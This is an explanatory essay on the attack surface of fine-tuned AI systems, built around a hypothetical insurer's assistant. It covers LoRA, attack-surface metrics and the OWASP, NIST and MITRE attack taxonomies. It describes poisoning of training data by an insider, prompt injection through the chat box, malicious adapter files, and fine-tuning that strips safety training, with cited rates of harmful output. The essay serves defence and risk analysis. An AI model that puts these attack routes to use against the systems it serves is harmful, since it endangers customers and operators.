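# The attack surface of fine-tuned generative AI systems

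## Fine-tuning and the parts of a fine-tuned system

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Companies fine-tune generative models, which produce text, images or other content, to suit a trade or a particular job. Fine-tuning also gives attackers new places to act, including the training examples, the files a team downloads and the services that run the training. Security practitioners call all such places together the attack surface. Finding them requires some knowledge of what a fine-tuning run does and what surrounds the model afterwards.

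A hypothetical insurer wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about policies and claims. Its engineers download a language model whose developer has published its 8 billion weights (an open-weight model) and fine-tune it on 20,000 past customer conversations. They then deploy it with a search over the company's documents and a tool that issues small refunds. This plan is an ordinary one. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that the information company Thomson Reuters began with fairly simple fine-tuning, found that the targeted abilities improved while others deteriorated, and moved on to heavier retraining of an open-weight model.

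### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A reply of 100 tokens takes 100 rounds, and the model's weights stay the same throughout. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, networks that score how relevant each token is to the others. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives the example of "bank", which the model can interpret correctly because "river" is nearby.

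A developer first sets a model's weights in pre-training, by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the training procedure adjusts the strength of connections between simple processing units whenever the model makes mistakes. Nobody writes rules for the model, so a security reviewer cannot open a file and find the line that stops the assistant from disclosing another customer's address. If the model has learned to withhold the address, that behaviour is spread across billions of weights.

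The *International AI Safety Report* uses "base model" only for a model that has been pre-trained but not trained further. Security work benefits from a broader definition, in which the base model is whatever model a fine-tuning run starts from. The insurer's base model has already had safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. Later fine-tuning can weaken the effects of that training.

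### What happens in a fine-tuning run

Take one conversation from the insurer's archive. A customer asked when the company would pay a windscreen claim, and the support agent replied, "Within five working days." The training program feeds the model the question and the first word of the reply, then reads off the probability that the model gives to the word that came next, "five". Suppose it is 0.10. The loss, a number that measures the error, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 2.30. Had the model given "five" a probability of 0.60, the loss would have been only 0.51. Over a whole reply the program adds up these terms:

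Loss = −Σ log p(token | all the text before it)

It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For each weight it is training, it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Programs usually process examples in batches. With 32 conversations per batch, one pass through the insurer's 20,000 takes 625 steps.

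The calculation does not account for whether the reply was true. Even if the agent was wrong and the policy allowed ten days, the same step makes "five" more likely. Good and bad examples change the weights by the same arithmetic, so access to the training data is useful to an attacker.

This method is called supervised fine-tuning. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) states that it is formally "no different from pre-training", because both train the model to predict the next token. Fine-tuning uses different data, and it commonly uses masking, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as setting the loss to zero on everything except the assistant's replies. Masking keeps training from pushing the model to reproduce customers' questions. The questions still affect training, because the model sees them as context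 and learns to tie each reply to the kind of request that preceded it.

Fine-tuning also takes far less computation than pre-training. Türkoğlu reports that the supervised stage for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, took 4.9 units of computation, about 0.13% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. These figures leave out the cost of human labelling.

### Training on preferences and rewards

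Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of good answers. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, and other methods make use of this.

In preference fine-tuning, each example contains a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference, which limits how far the new model can drift from it.

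In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes answers during training, and those answers are scored. The score can come from a program that checks the result or from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. When the preferences come from people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. If two of four answers score 1 and the other two score 0, the average is 0.5, and training makes the answers that scored 1 more likely and those that scored 0 less likely.

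*Cortex Training*, a page by the data company Snowflake about its own training service, applies the distinction to customer service. A model learns from demonstrations how to diagnose a problem and follow an escalation policy. Scored outcomes can teach it when to call a billing system or pass the customer to a human. An attacker who wanted to influence the insurer's assistant would therefore look for the replies in the archive, the choices between pairs of answers, or the program that gives the scores, depending on the training method.

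The methods also differ in how much information each example can add to the weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells fine-tuning, argues that supervised training supplies information with every token, while a scored answer supplies roughly one bit regardless of its length. For answers thousands of tokens long, scoring therefore supplies about a thousandth as much information per token. The argument is rough, but it suggests that a model learns a specific phrase far more easily from a written example than from a reward.

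### Adapters and the arithmetic of LoRA

Updating all 8 billion weights takes a lot of memory because the training program must store a gradient and running statistics for each weight, as well as the weight itself. Many teams instead train an adapter, a small separate set of weights that they add to the base model to change its behaviour. The leading method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that fine-tuning changes a weight matrix in a fairly simple way, which the product of two thin matrices can capture.

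A weight matrix W is a grid of numbers by which one layer of the model multiplies its input. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two new matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank, which the engineers choose. The constant α scales the adapter's effect. The program multiplies BA by α/r before adding it to W, so if α is 32 and r is 16, it multiplies BA by 2.

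*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8-billion-weight model, which is the same size as the insurer's, has an internal width of 4,096, so some of its matrices measure 4,096 by 4,096.

- The full matrix W holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers.
- At rank 16, B holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers and A holds 16 × 4,096 = 65,536.
- The run therefore trains 131,072 numbers in place of 16,777,216, or 0.78%.

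Training only 0.78% as many numbers as W contains can still change every number in W, because the product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 grid. The low rank restricts the pattern of the change, which must be a combination of 16 simple patterns. B starts at zero, so before the first training step the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model.

Thinking Machines Lab counts about 0.70 billion trained numbers for a rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A rank-16 adapter would have roughly 44 million, about half a percent of the model's total. At two bytes per number, the insurer's adapter would take up about 88 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the base model. A file of that size is quick to copy between machines or post on a public site, and a single server can hold many adapters and switch between them.

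The insurer can also merge its adapter by adding the scaled BA to W once and saving the result. Hu and colleagues point out that a merged model runs as fast as a fully fine-tuned one and that subtracting the same product recovers the original W. The subtraction requires A and B, and someone who receives only the merged file has no separate adapter to inspect or remove.

Researchers have only partly settled how closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found that the two perform equally on small and medium-sized datasets when the adapter covers all layers, but that LoRA falls behind once the data exceeds the adapter's capacity. The insurer's 20,000 conversations are probably well within the range where the two perform equally. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights that full fine-tuning does not, and that these directions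 cause the model to forget some of its earlier training. Because models with equal task scores can still differ internally, a security finding about one method needs to be checked on the other before anyone relies on it there.

### The insurer's assistant, part by part

A fine-tuned model does nothing for customers until other software surrounds it. In the order in which the insurer acquires or builds them, the parts of its system are these:

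| Part | What it is | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The downloaded model with 8 billion weights | An outside developer trained it; the insurer chose the version |
| Training data | 20,000 past conversations | Customers and support staff wrote them; the insurer selects and cleans them |
| Training job | The code, settings and machines that compute the loss and update the weights | The insurer's engineers, relying on open-source libraries |
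| Adapter | The roughly 44 million numbers that the job produces | The insurer |
| Model files | Weights, adapter, configuration, and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens | The insurer, for its own copies; a public hosting site, for the originals |
| Serving software | The program that loads the files and generates replies | Outside developers write it; the insurer runs it |
| Application | The chat page, the standing instructions and the document search | The insurer, though outsiders write some of the documents |
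| Tools | The function that issues small refunds | The insurer's payments team |

No single organisation controls all eight parts. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe that generative AI spreads data collection, training and deployment across several organisations more than older predictive systems do. The insurer answers to its customers for every part, including those it did not help make.

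Suppose a customer writes that the company has charged a late fee twice. The application joins its standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message and any passages the document search found into one text, and the serving software runs the model on it. The model only produces text. If that text has the form of a refund request, the application's code reads it and calls the payment function. A £20 limit inside the payment function holds whatever the model writes, but a limit in the system prompt is only part of the input, and the model may not follow it. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of such applications to combining these texts, because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

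Document search and fine-tuning change the assistant's answers in different ways. Türkoğlu describes an experiment in which a system searching a 2016 copy of Wikipedia correctly named 70% of that year's world leaders but only 4% of the leaders of 2018. Swapping the document collection changed the answers without any retraining. If the insurer finds a false document, it can delete the document, and the next answer improves. False information learned in fine-tuning stays in the weights until someone retrains the model or removes the adapter.

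### Training in-house or through a service

The insurer could hand the training job to a hosted fine-tuning service. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service where the customer supplies the data, the training code and the scoring, and the company runs the machines. The customer uses them through an API, an interface that other programs call over a network. Snowflake also manages the hardware while its customers decide how to train open-weight models. With a closed model, the provider also keeps the weights, and the customer can only send requests to the fine-tuned model.

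If the insurer fine-tunes the model in-house, it must secure its own machines and storage, but the 20,000 conversations stay with it and its engineers can examine every file. If it uses a hosted service, the provider secures the machines and storage but receives a copy of the conversations. The insurer then depends on the provider's staff and on how well the provider separates one customer from another. The provider also faces a risk, since anyone with an account can upload training data, including someone who wants to remove a model's safety training.

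Hosted fine-tuning services can also close, and OpenAI is winding its own down. Active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice that a customer quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Their tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models, but a customer who discovers unwanted behavior in one after the deadline won't be able to train it out on OpenAI's service.

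### What there is to protect, and from whom

Security teams commonly aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can obtain information, so one policyholder cannot get another's medical details from the assistant. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or behaviour without authorisation, for example by editing the adapter or steering the refund tool. Availability means that the system works when its users need it.

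A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, such as a payment function that accepts any amount. The attacker reaches it through an entry point, such as the chat box. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they know and what they want.

For the insurer, one threat model might describe a policyholder who can type into the chat and upload documents, knows nothing about the weights and wants refunds the company does not owe. Another might describe a contractor who can edit the conversation archive before training. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that researchers most often assume an attacker like the contractor, who can insert training examples but cannot touch the weights directly. A limit on refunds would cap much of what the policyholder could gain, but it would not stop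 the contractor from teaching the assistant to give customers false answers about their cover.

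## What "attack surface" means in software and in a generative model

The policyholder reaches the insurer's assistant through the chat box, and the contractor reaches it through the conversation archive. A security team that wants to stop both needs a list of these entry points, and "attack surface" originally meant that list. Many people now also use the term for a system's weaknesses, and the two meanings require different work when the system is a fine-tuned model.

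### Counting ways in instead of bugs

Michael Howard, a security engineer at Microsoft, brought the phrase "attack surface" into software security in 2003. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) also found it in a 1972 patent, where it meant the tip of a drill. In 2003, *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing) used the concept to compare versions of Windows. People usually judged whether a new version was more secure by counting the bugs in its code or the security bulletins that mentioned it. A bug count leaves out undiscovered bugs, perhaps including the one an attacker will use, and gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a serious one. A bulletin count ignores how a particular machine is set up.

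Howard and colleagues counted attack opportunities, which are features such as open network connections, enabled guest accounts and loose file permissions. They described these along three dimensions: "targets and enablers" are the programs and data that an attacker wants to control or uses to gain that control, "channels and protocols" are the means of reaching them, and "access rights" determine who may do what. In a scoring based on 20 weighted features, a default installation of Windows Server 2003 scored far lower than earlier versions. Turning on the web server raised its score only slightly but raised the score of Windows NT 4.0 greatly.

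The score measured whether one version gave attackers more opportunities than another, but not how secure either version was. It also depended on experts who knew the history of attacks on Windows, and a new kind of system has no comparable history for experts to draw on.

### The three-part definition

Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System’s Attack Surface*, replaced the experts' list with a rule. They started from the observation that many attacks require the attacker to send data into a system or receive data from it. The attack surface is then whatever allows this, and they wrote it as a triple, ⟨M, C, I⟩:

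- M is the set of entry points and exit points, the pieces of code that take data in from outside or send it out.
- C is the set of channels, such as network connections, through which an attacker reaches that code.
- I is the set of untrusted data items: files, database records and other stored data that the system reads or writes and an attacker can also get at.

Entry points can be indirect. If a login function receives a password and passes it to an authentication function, the second function is an entry point too. Stored data belongs in the triple because an attacker who never connects to the system can write to a file today that the system reads next month.

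They proved from this definition that if system A has every entry point, channel and data item that system B has, plus at least one more, then, other things being equal, A faces every potential attack that B faces and at least one that B does not. Something outside A can use an extra entry point, for example, which allows a sequence of events that B cannot go through.

The theorem only compares systems when one surface contains the other. For other cases Manadhata and colleagues gave each item a weight, its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to gain access to it. Code that runs with full control of the machine has a high damage potential, and code that answers only logged-in users demands more effort. Adding up the weights gives three numbers:

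Measurement = ⟨Σ damage/effort over M, Σ damage/effort over C, Σ damage/effort over I⟩

### A mail server, measured

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) carried out this calculation on two mail servers, Cyrus and Courier, in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*. They gave a damage value of 4 to the single account that runs all the Cyrus code, which can open every user's mail. An ordinary logged-in user scored 3, and full control of the machine scored 5. The effort values ran from 1, for code anyone can call, to 4, for code only a mail administrator can call.

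| Who can call the code | Entry and exit points | Damage/effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, before logging in | 40 | 4/1 | 160.0 |
| Logged-in users | 35 | 4/3 | 46.7 |
| Administrators | 37 | 4/4 | 37.0 |
| Anonymous users | 35 | 4/1 | 140.0 |
| Total | 147 | | 383.7 |

Cyrus also opens three network channels to anyone, worth 1 each, and one local channel that requires a login, worth 1/4, for a total of 3.25. For stored data, the researchers counted each file twice, once for reading and once for writing. Fifty of these items were open to anyone (1 each), 26 required the Cyrus account (1/4 each) and 50 required full control of the machine (1/5 each), for a total of 50 + 6.5 + 10 = 66.5.

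About half of the 147 points need no login, yet they contribute 300 of the 383.7 total. An administrator could reduce the total by 140 by switching off anonymous access, without finding or fixing any bugs. The measurement is mainly useful for identifying reductions like this.

The same arithmetic on Courier's counts gives about 473.7 for code, 2.25 for channels and 72.13 for data. (Courier's published code total is higher, but it does not follow from the published counts.) Cyrus therefore has a smaller attack surface than Courier in code and data but a larger one in channels, and the operator has to decide which difference matters more.

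The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can change which system scores higher. When Manadhata and colleagues varied them for two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD scored lower than Wu-FTPD under one set (349.7 against 444.6) and higher under another (1,785.3 against 1,672.1). They also surveyed 20 system administrators, of whom 70% agreed that the damage-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use something. They did not check the final scores against real attacks, so the scores are less well supported than the list of entry points.

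### The size of a surface and the quality of what lies behind it

A large measurement does not mean that a system has many flaws, and few flaws do not make the measurement small. Manadhata and colleagues state this outright: the measurement does not represent code quality. The formal paper shows where quality drops out. An ordinary risk estimate would multiply each weight by the probability p that the code in question has an exploitable flaw:

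Risk = Σ p × damage/effort

Nobody can predict undiscovered flaws with much confidence, so Manadhata and colleagues set p to 1 everywhere, which assumes that every entry point has a flaw behind it. The attack surface measurement is what remains of the risk estimate under that assumption.

Howard and colleagues had already defined a vulnerability separately, as a difference between what a system does and what its designers intended. Their example is a program that should process up to 512 characters of text and reject anything longer. If the programmer forgets to check the length, an attacker can send a longer text and get part of it to run as code. The input field is an entry point in both the correct and the faulty program, but only the faulty one has a vulnerability.

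A team can sometimes protect a system by changing only the entry point. The Sasser worm exploited a memory flaw behind a Windows interface that anyone could call on Windows 2000 and XP. Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003 to reduce the attack surface, and the worm did not affect that version. Manadhata and colleagues call the case anecdotal evidence, which seems right.

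Official usage still defines an attack surface by the ways into a system. NIST's current glossary gives three nearly identical definitions of *attack surface*, all describing "points on the boundary of a system" where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The word "try" means that a point counts whether or not the attempt would succeed. The phrase "cause an effect" makes the definition somewhat broader than the 2007 one, which covered only sending and receiving data and left out side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing. The NIST wording also applies to a single component, so the insurer can draw one boundary around its training job and another around the live assistant.

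### The entry points of the insurer's assistant

The table below uses this definition to map the insurer's attack surface. The last column shows which parts fine-tuning adds and which would exist even if the insurer ran the same downloaded model unmodified.

| Entry point | Who can put data there | When the data takes effect | Present without fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat box | Any customer | In the same conversation | Yes |
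| Uploaded and searchable documents | Customers, staff, outside authors | When the application passes the text to the model | Yes |
| Results from the refund tool | The payments system | In the same conversation | Yes |
| Base model files | The model's developer, the hosting site | When the insurer loads them | Yes |
| Serving software and its updates | Outside developers | When the insurer installs them | Yes |
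| Conversation archive, as training data | Past customers, support staff, the contractor | After the next training run | No |
| Training code and settings | The insurer's engineers, authors of open-source libraries | During the next training run | No |
| Adapter file | Anyone who can write to its storage | When the serving software next loads it | No |

The archive existed before the insurer considered fine-tuning, but nothing in the assistant read it. It became part of the attack surface when the training program first read it. Under the 2007 definition, the archive is an untrusted data item and the code that reads it is a direct entry point. The adapter appears twice, as an output of the training job and as an input to the serving software.

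Data also leaves through exit points, which are the assistant's replies, the refund requests and the logs. It can also leave in a copy of the adapter, whose weights reflect what the model learned from customers' conversations.

An organisation that adapts a model takes on responsibility for the three rows marked "No". OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, part of a free guide by a non-profit body for software security, explains that this responsibility covers the fine-tuning data, the training process, the resulting files and the decision to release them. If the insurer uses a hosted fine-tuning service, the map also includes the interface through which it uploads its conversations. OWASP lists fine-tuning data and settings beside system prompts and search indexes in its table of security entry points, and tells teams to ask which untrusted data or instructions can change the model's behaviour.

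A map like this also shows where files cross from a less protected place to a better protected one. In the system diagram in No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a chapter from a practitioner's book on AI security, the trained model passes from a low-trust development environment to a higher-trust live environment. If the insurer guards its live servers closely but lets 15 people write to the folder where the training job saves adapters, the folder is the easier way in.

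### Where the definition strains

Each of the 147 points in Cyrus accepts a fairly narrow kind of input, whereas the chat box accepts any text, and the model may treat any part of that text as an instruction. Howard and colleagues could separate ordinary data from "executables", data that some program will run. The 2007 method uses a similar distinction when it weights stored items by type, because a file can contain executable code and a Windows registry entry cannot. The distinction fails for a language model because instructions and data arrive as the same type of text, and prompt injection relies on this.

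Adding up entry points therefore gives odd results. A claims form with 40 fields, each of which checks its input and has a weight of 1, measures 40. A chat box with a weight of 5 measures 5, but few security engineers would call it eight times safer. Manadhata and colleagues recognized this problem and gave their own example, in which a system with 1,000 entry points of weight 1 measures larger than a system with a single entry point of weight 999, even though the first is intuitively more secure. They set the problem aside because they meant to compare only similar systems, in which such extremes should not arise. That was reasonable for mail servers, but it means the insurer can usefully compare the assistant's score with very little besides the score of last year's assistant.

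Damage potential is also harder to assign. In Cyrus, it comes from the account that runs the code. In the assistant, it depends on what the application does with the model's text. If the insurer's payments team raises the refund limit from £20 to £2,000, the chat box becomes a far more valuable target, although nobody has changed the chat box or the model. The damage value therefore belongs to the whole path from the chat box to the payment function. Some of the administrators in the 2007 survey similarly objected that the damage potential of a channel or data item depends on the code that processes it. OWASP accordingly advises teams to work out what a model can read, disclose, modify or trigger, and with whose privileges.

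Training data poses a different problem because its effects can appear long after it enters the system. Suppose a customer sends a misleading message in March, the insurer trains on it in June, and the assistant repeats the error to other customers in July. The definition covers this case because it includes stored data. But if the insurer closes the entry point in July by restricting who can write to the archive, that protects the next training run, while the adapter already in use keeps what it learned from the March message.

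Defining a vulnerability as actual behaviour minus intended behaviour requires a statement of the intended behaviour. For the 512-character program, somebody can write that in two lines. The insurer can write some rules, such as never giving out another customer's address, but it cannot list the right reply to every possible message, so it has to test a sample of messages. OWASP cautions that evaluating a model characterises its behaviour but does not prove it correct.

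So the weakness behind a chat box tends to appear as a rate. If one attempt in 100 gets past the assistant's rules, and attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and the true figure is probably higher because a persistent attacker learns from failures. Setting p to 1, a deliberately cautious assumption for mail servers, is close to accurate for a chat box that allows unlimited attempts.

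### Two claims in one sentence

"Fine-tuning enlarges the attack surface" can mean that fine-tuning adds entry points. It can also mean that fine-tuning makes the model more vulnerable to attacks through the prompt, an entry point it already had. In the risk formula, new entry points add terms to the sum, while greater vulnerability to prompt attacks raises p in an existing term.

The claim about new entry points needs no experiment. Li and colleagues argue that reliance on training data, weight updates and reusable components gives attackers more ways in, and the three "No" rows in the insurer's map are examples. The 2007 theorem also applies, as long as the insurer adds fine-tuning and removes nothing. If fine-tuning taught the assistant enough about the company's policies that the insurer could remove the document search, neither surface would contain the other, and the theorem would not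 establish which was larger.

Whether fine-tuning weakens a model has to be measured. Fraser (2025) says it is known that fine-tuning can remove safety training, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Cisco's *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment* reports that 26% to 28% of responses were harmful for three fine-tuned versions of the early open model Llama-2-7B, compared with 1.6% for the original. The testers used the same kind of prompt for the fine-tuned models as for the original, so these results don't show a new entry point for attacks.

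An example with invented numbers shows how much the two claims can differ. The insurer's chat box has a weight of 5 and a 0.1 probability of an exploitable weakness. Fine-tuning adds the archive, with a weight of 4/3, and the adapter file, with a weight of 4/4. Each of these also has a 0.1 probability of an exploitable weakness.

| Situation | Surface (every p set to 1) | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.00 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.50 |
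| After, with a weaker model (chat box p = 0.3) | 7.33 | 1.50 + 0.23 = 1.73 |
| After, with a stronger model (chat box p = 0.05) | 7.33 | 0.25 + 0.23 = 0.48 |

The surface grows by the same amount in both cases, but the risk more than triples in one and falls slightly in the other. The fall could happen if the insurer included good examples of refusals in its training data. With the weaker model, most of the added risk comes from the old entry point. A team that looked only at the surface would spend its time on the archive and the adapter and miss the larger increase in risk at the old entry point.

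### The strict sense and the broad one

Writers rarely state which sense they mean. Theisen and colleagues reviewed 644 works that used the phrase and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. The rest included 48 different definitions. Theisen and colleagues sorted the definitions that other authors had cited into six themes, ranging from the strict sense of entry points, channels and data to "reachable vulnerabilities", under which a system without flaws has no attack surface. They advise authors to choose a definition and state it.

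OWASP mostly uses the term in the strict sense. Its *Runtime conventional security threats* lists stealing a model by breaking into a live system separately from stealing it through ordinary queries and from a leak during development. The loss is the same in all three cases, but the attacker's route differs. An older OWASP page organizes its threat matrix by attack surface and lifecycle stage.

Security vendors and the trade press often use the term in the broad sense. Trend Micro's *What Is An Attack Surface?* counts vulnerabilities together with access points. SC Media lists four "attack surfaces" of AI applications, one of which is disclosure of information by the model, an outcome that an attacker could reach by several routes. No Starch Press starts from ways to enter or compromise a system, then argues that an AI app disproportionately enlarges a phone's attack surface, partly because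 the app can plan and act by itself. That ability affects how much damage an attack could do. TAO Daily's *Cisco Warns* does not separate the size of the attack surface from how often attacks succeed. It reports higher jailbreak rates for fine-tuned models and concludes that fine-tuning results in "a substantially broader attack surface".

The broad sense of "attack surface" is loose, but it is useful if including model behaviour leads someone to test that behaviour. A team that lists only entry points will see no change in the chat box after a training run, although the model behind it may now refuse far fewer requests. Conventional tools will not detect the change either. SC Media notes that a code scanner can find a password left in a program but cannot tell that a model has memorised one from its training data. The usual advice to close unneeded entry points is also little help, because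 the chat box is the product.

The strict sense is useful because a team can act on it. An entry point has a location, an owner and a list of people who can reach it, so the team can remove or restrict it without knowing what flaws lie behind it. Under the "reachable vulnerabilities" reading, the team can't know the size of the surface until it has found every flaw, which is impossible in practice for a language model. The broad sense also makes it harder to see which fix each problem needs. Further safety training can help restore a model's refusals, but the team has to restrict access to the archive to stop a contractor from editing it.

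On balance, the strict sense is more useful, provided the team records the model's behaviour elsewhere. The simplest way is to add a column to the insurer's map for the latest test results at each entry point. After the June training run, the chat box's row would differ from May's only in that column, which might show that attacks that used to fail now succeed.

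## The attack categories security teams use

The insurer's map shows where someone could attack the assistant. The insurer's security team also needs common names for the attacks, so that testers, managers and outside suppliers mean the same thing by "poisoning" or "injection". Several organisations publish lists of attacks, but they group them by different properties, such as the attacker's goal, the technique, or when in the model's life the attack happens. All of these lists cover the contractor who edits the conversation archive, each under a different heading, but hardly any cover an engineer who weakens the assistant's safety training by accident.

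### Sorting by the attacker's goal

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by five properties: the type of AI system, the life-cycle stage at which the attacker acts, the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. The contractor attacks a generative system during training to damage its integrity, and can edit the training data but knows nothing about the weights. The policyholder attacks the same system after deployment.

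Security teams classify attacks mainly by the attacker's goal. For generative AI, the categories are availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and supply chain attacks. Misuse means getting around a developer's restrictions, for instance to obtain harmful instructions. Supply chain attacks are defined by the route into the system rather than the goal, so they overlap with the other categories. For example, someone who tampers with a downloaded model still wants to damage its integrity or extract private data from it.

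The index has 20 entries under these headings but only 13 different attacks, because one attack can serve several goals. Prompt injection appears four times. A policyholder could use it to stop the assistant working, get an undeserved refund, read another customer's details or get help with something the developer prohibits. The repetition is useful because each goal requires its own protection. A £20 limit in the payment function reduces the loss from an undeserved refund, but it doesn't protect another customer's medical details.

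None of the 13 attacks is specific to fine-tuning. The contractor's edits count as data poisoning, or as targeted poisoning if they affect only certain questions, and the same labels would apply if an attacker tampered with pre-training data. The generative index also has no entry for copying a model by querying it. That attack, called "model extraction", appears only in the index for predictive AI, although the insurer would not want a competitor to copy its assistant.

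### Ranking risks by vote and by incident

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the risks of software built on language models. The third version came out in August 2026. Its order is as follows, with each risk's 2025 position in brackets:

1. Prompt injection (1)
2. Sensitive information disclosure (2)
3. Excessive agency, meaning more functions, permissions or autonomy than the model's job requires (6)
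4. Supply chain (3)
5. Data and model poisoning (4)
6. Unbounded consumption, where users can run up computation without limit (10)
7. Misinformation (9)
8. Hidden context exposure, which covers the system prompt and other text that users do not see (7, under a narrower name)
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the numerical index behind a document search (8)
10. Improper output handling, where other software uses the model's text without checking it (5)

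Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* all give this order. Cyber Security News gives a different one, with poisoning fourth, supply chain fifth and unbounded consumption last. The first order is more likely to be right, because Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, which reprints OWASP's own chart of the changes, also has unbounded consumption rising to sixth.

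Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For the new one, OWASP (2026) also compared that judgement with records of real incidents. ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes the procedure. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a category. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) contained enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight so that one noisy year of data would not overturn the view of hundreds of specialists.

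An example with invented scores out of 100 shows how much depends on the weights. One risk scores 95 in the vote and 10 in the incident data, and another scores 30 in the vote and 90 in the incident data.

- With weights of three-quarters and one-quarter, the first gets 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 10 = 73.75 and the second gets 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 90 = 45.
- With equal weights, the first gets 52.5 and the second gets 60, so their order reverses.

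Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made OWASP's top ten on incident data alone. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, explains that security teams work hard against injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if companies did not report attacks on their private applications. The incident data cannot distinguish these explanations, but counts of attempted and successful attacks from companies' own logs could.

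Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest gap of any category. According to Invicti, OWASP's reasoning is that other software now often acts directly on a model's wrong answer. Without any attack, the insurer's assistant could misread an account, conclude that the company charged a late fee twice and request a refund.

The vote and the incident data matched on sensitive information disclosure and on the rise of excessive agency. Some specialists still dispute the latter. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting that agency could make the system less secure. His argument hardly applies to a refund tool, which can do its job without being able to repair the system around it.

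### Where fine-tuning sits in the OWASP list

In the previous edition, OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defined data poisoning as manipulating pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. Invicti reports that the 2026 entry on poisoning also covers "fine-tuning subversion". The supply chain entry now includes misplaced trust in downloaded files. A malicious adapter from a public site could reasonably fall under either entry.

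Supply chain and poisoning each fell one place in 2026 only because excessive agency rose from sixth to third, passing both. Their fall is therefore not evidence that the risks of fine-tuning are becoming less serious. Supply chain still ranks directly above poisoning, as it did in 2025.

The incident data probably also undercounts problems with fine-tuned models. Public vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws in widely used products, because their users need a warning. If the insurer found a backdoor in an adapter that only it used, it would have little reason to file a public record.

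OWASP's main advice in the new edition is to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when they do. This suits the refund tool, but it offers little protection against the contractor's false answers, which can lead customers to give up valid claims.

The list covers the model only as a component of an application. OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 for models that act through tools and keep memory between sessions. The insurer's assistant answers questions and issues refunds, so its team needs to consult both lists.

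### Cataloguing techniques and dividing up responsibility

MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It follows the model of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional computer networks. Each technique has an identifier and belongs to one or more tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as gaining access or stealing data. An investigator can describe an incident as a sequence of techniques. In the contractor's case, the sequence might begin with using a valid account and continue with poisoning training data.

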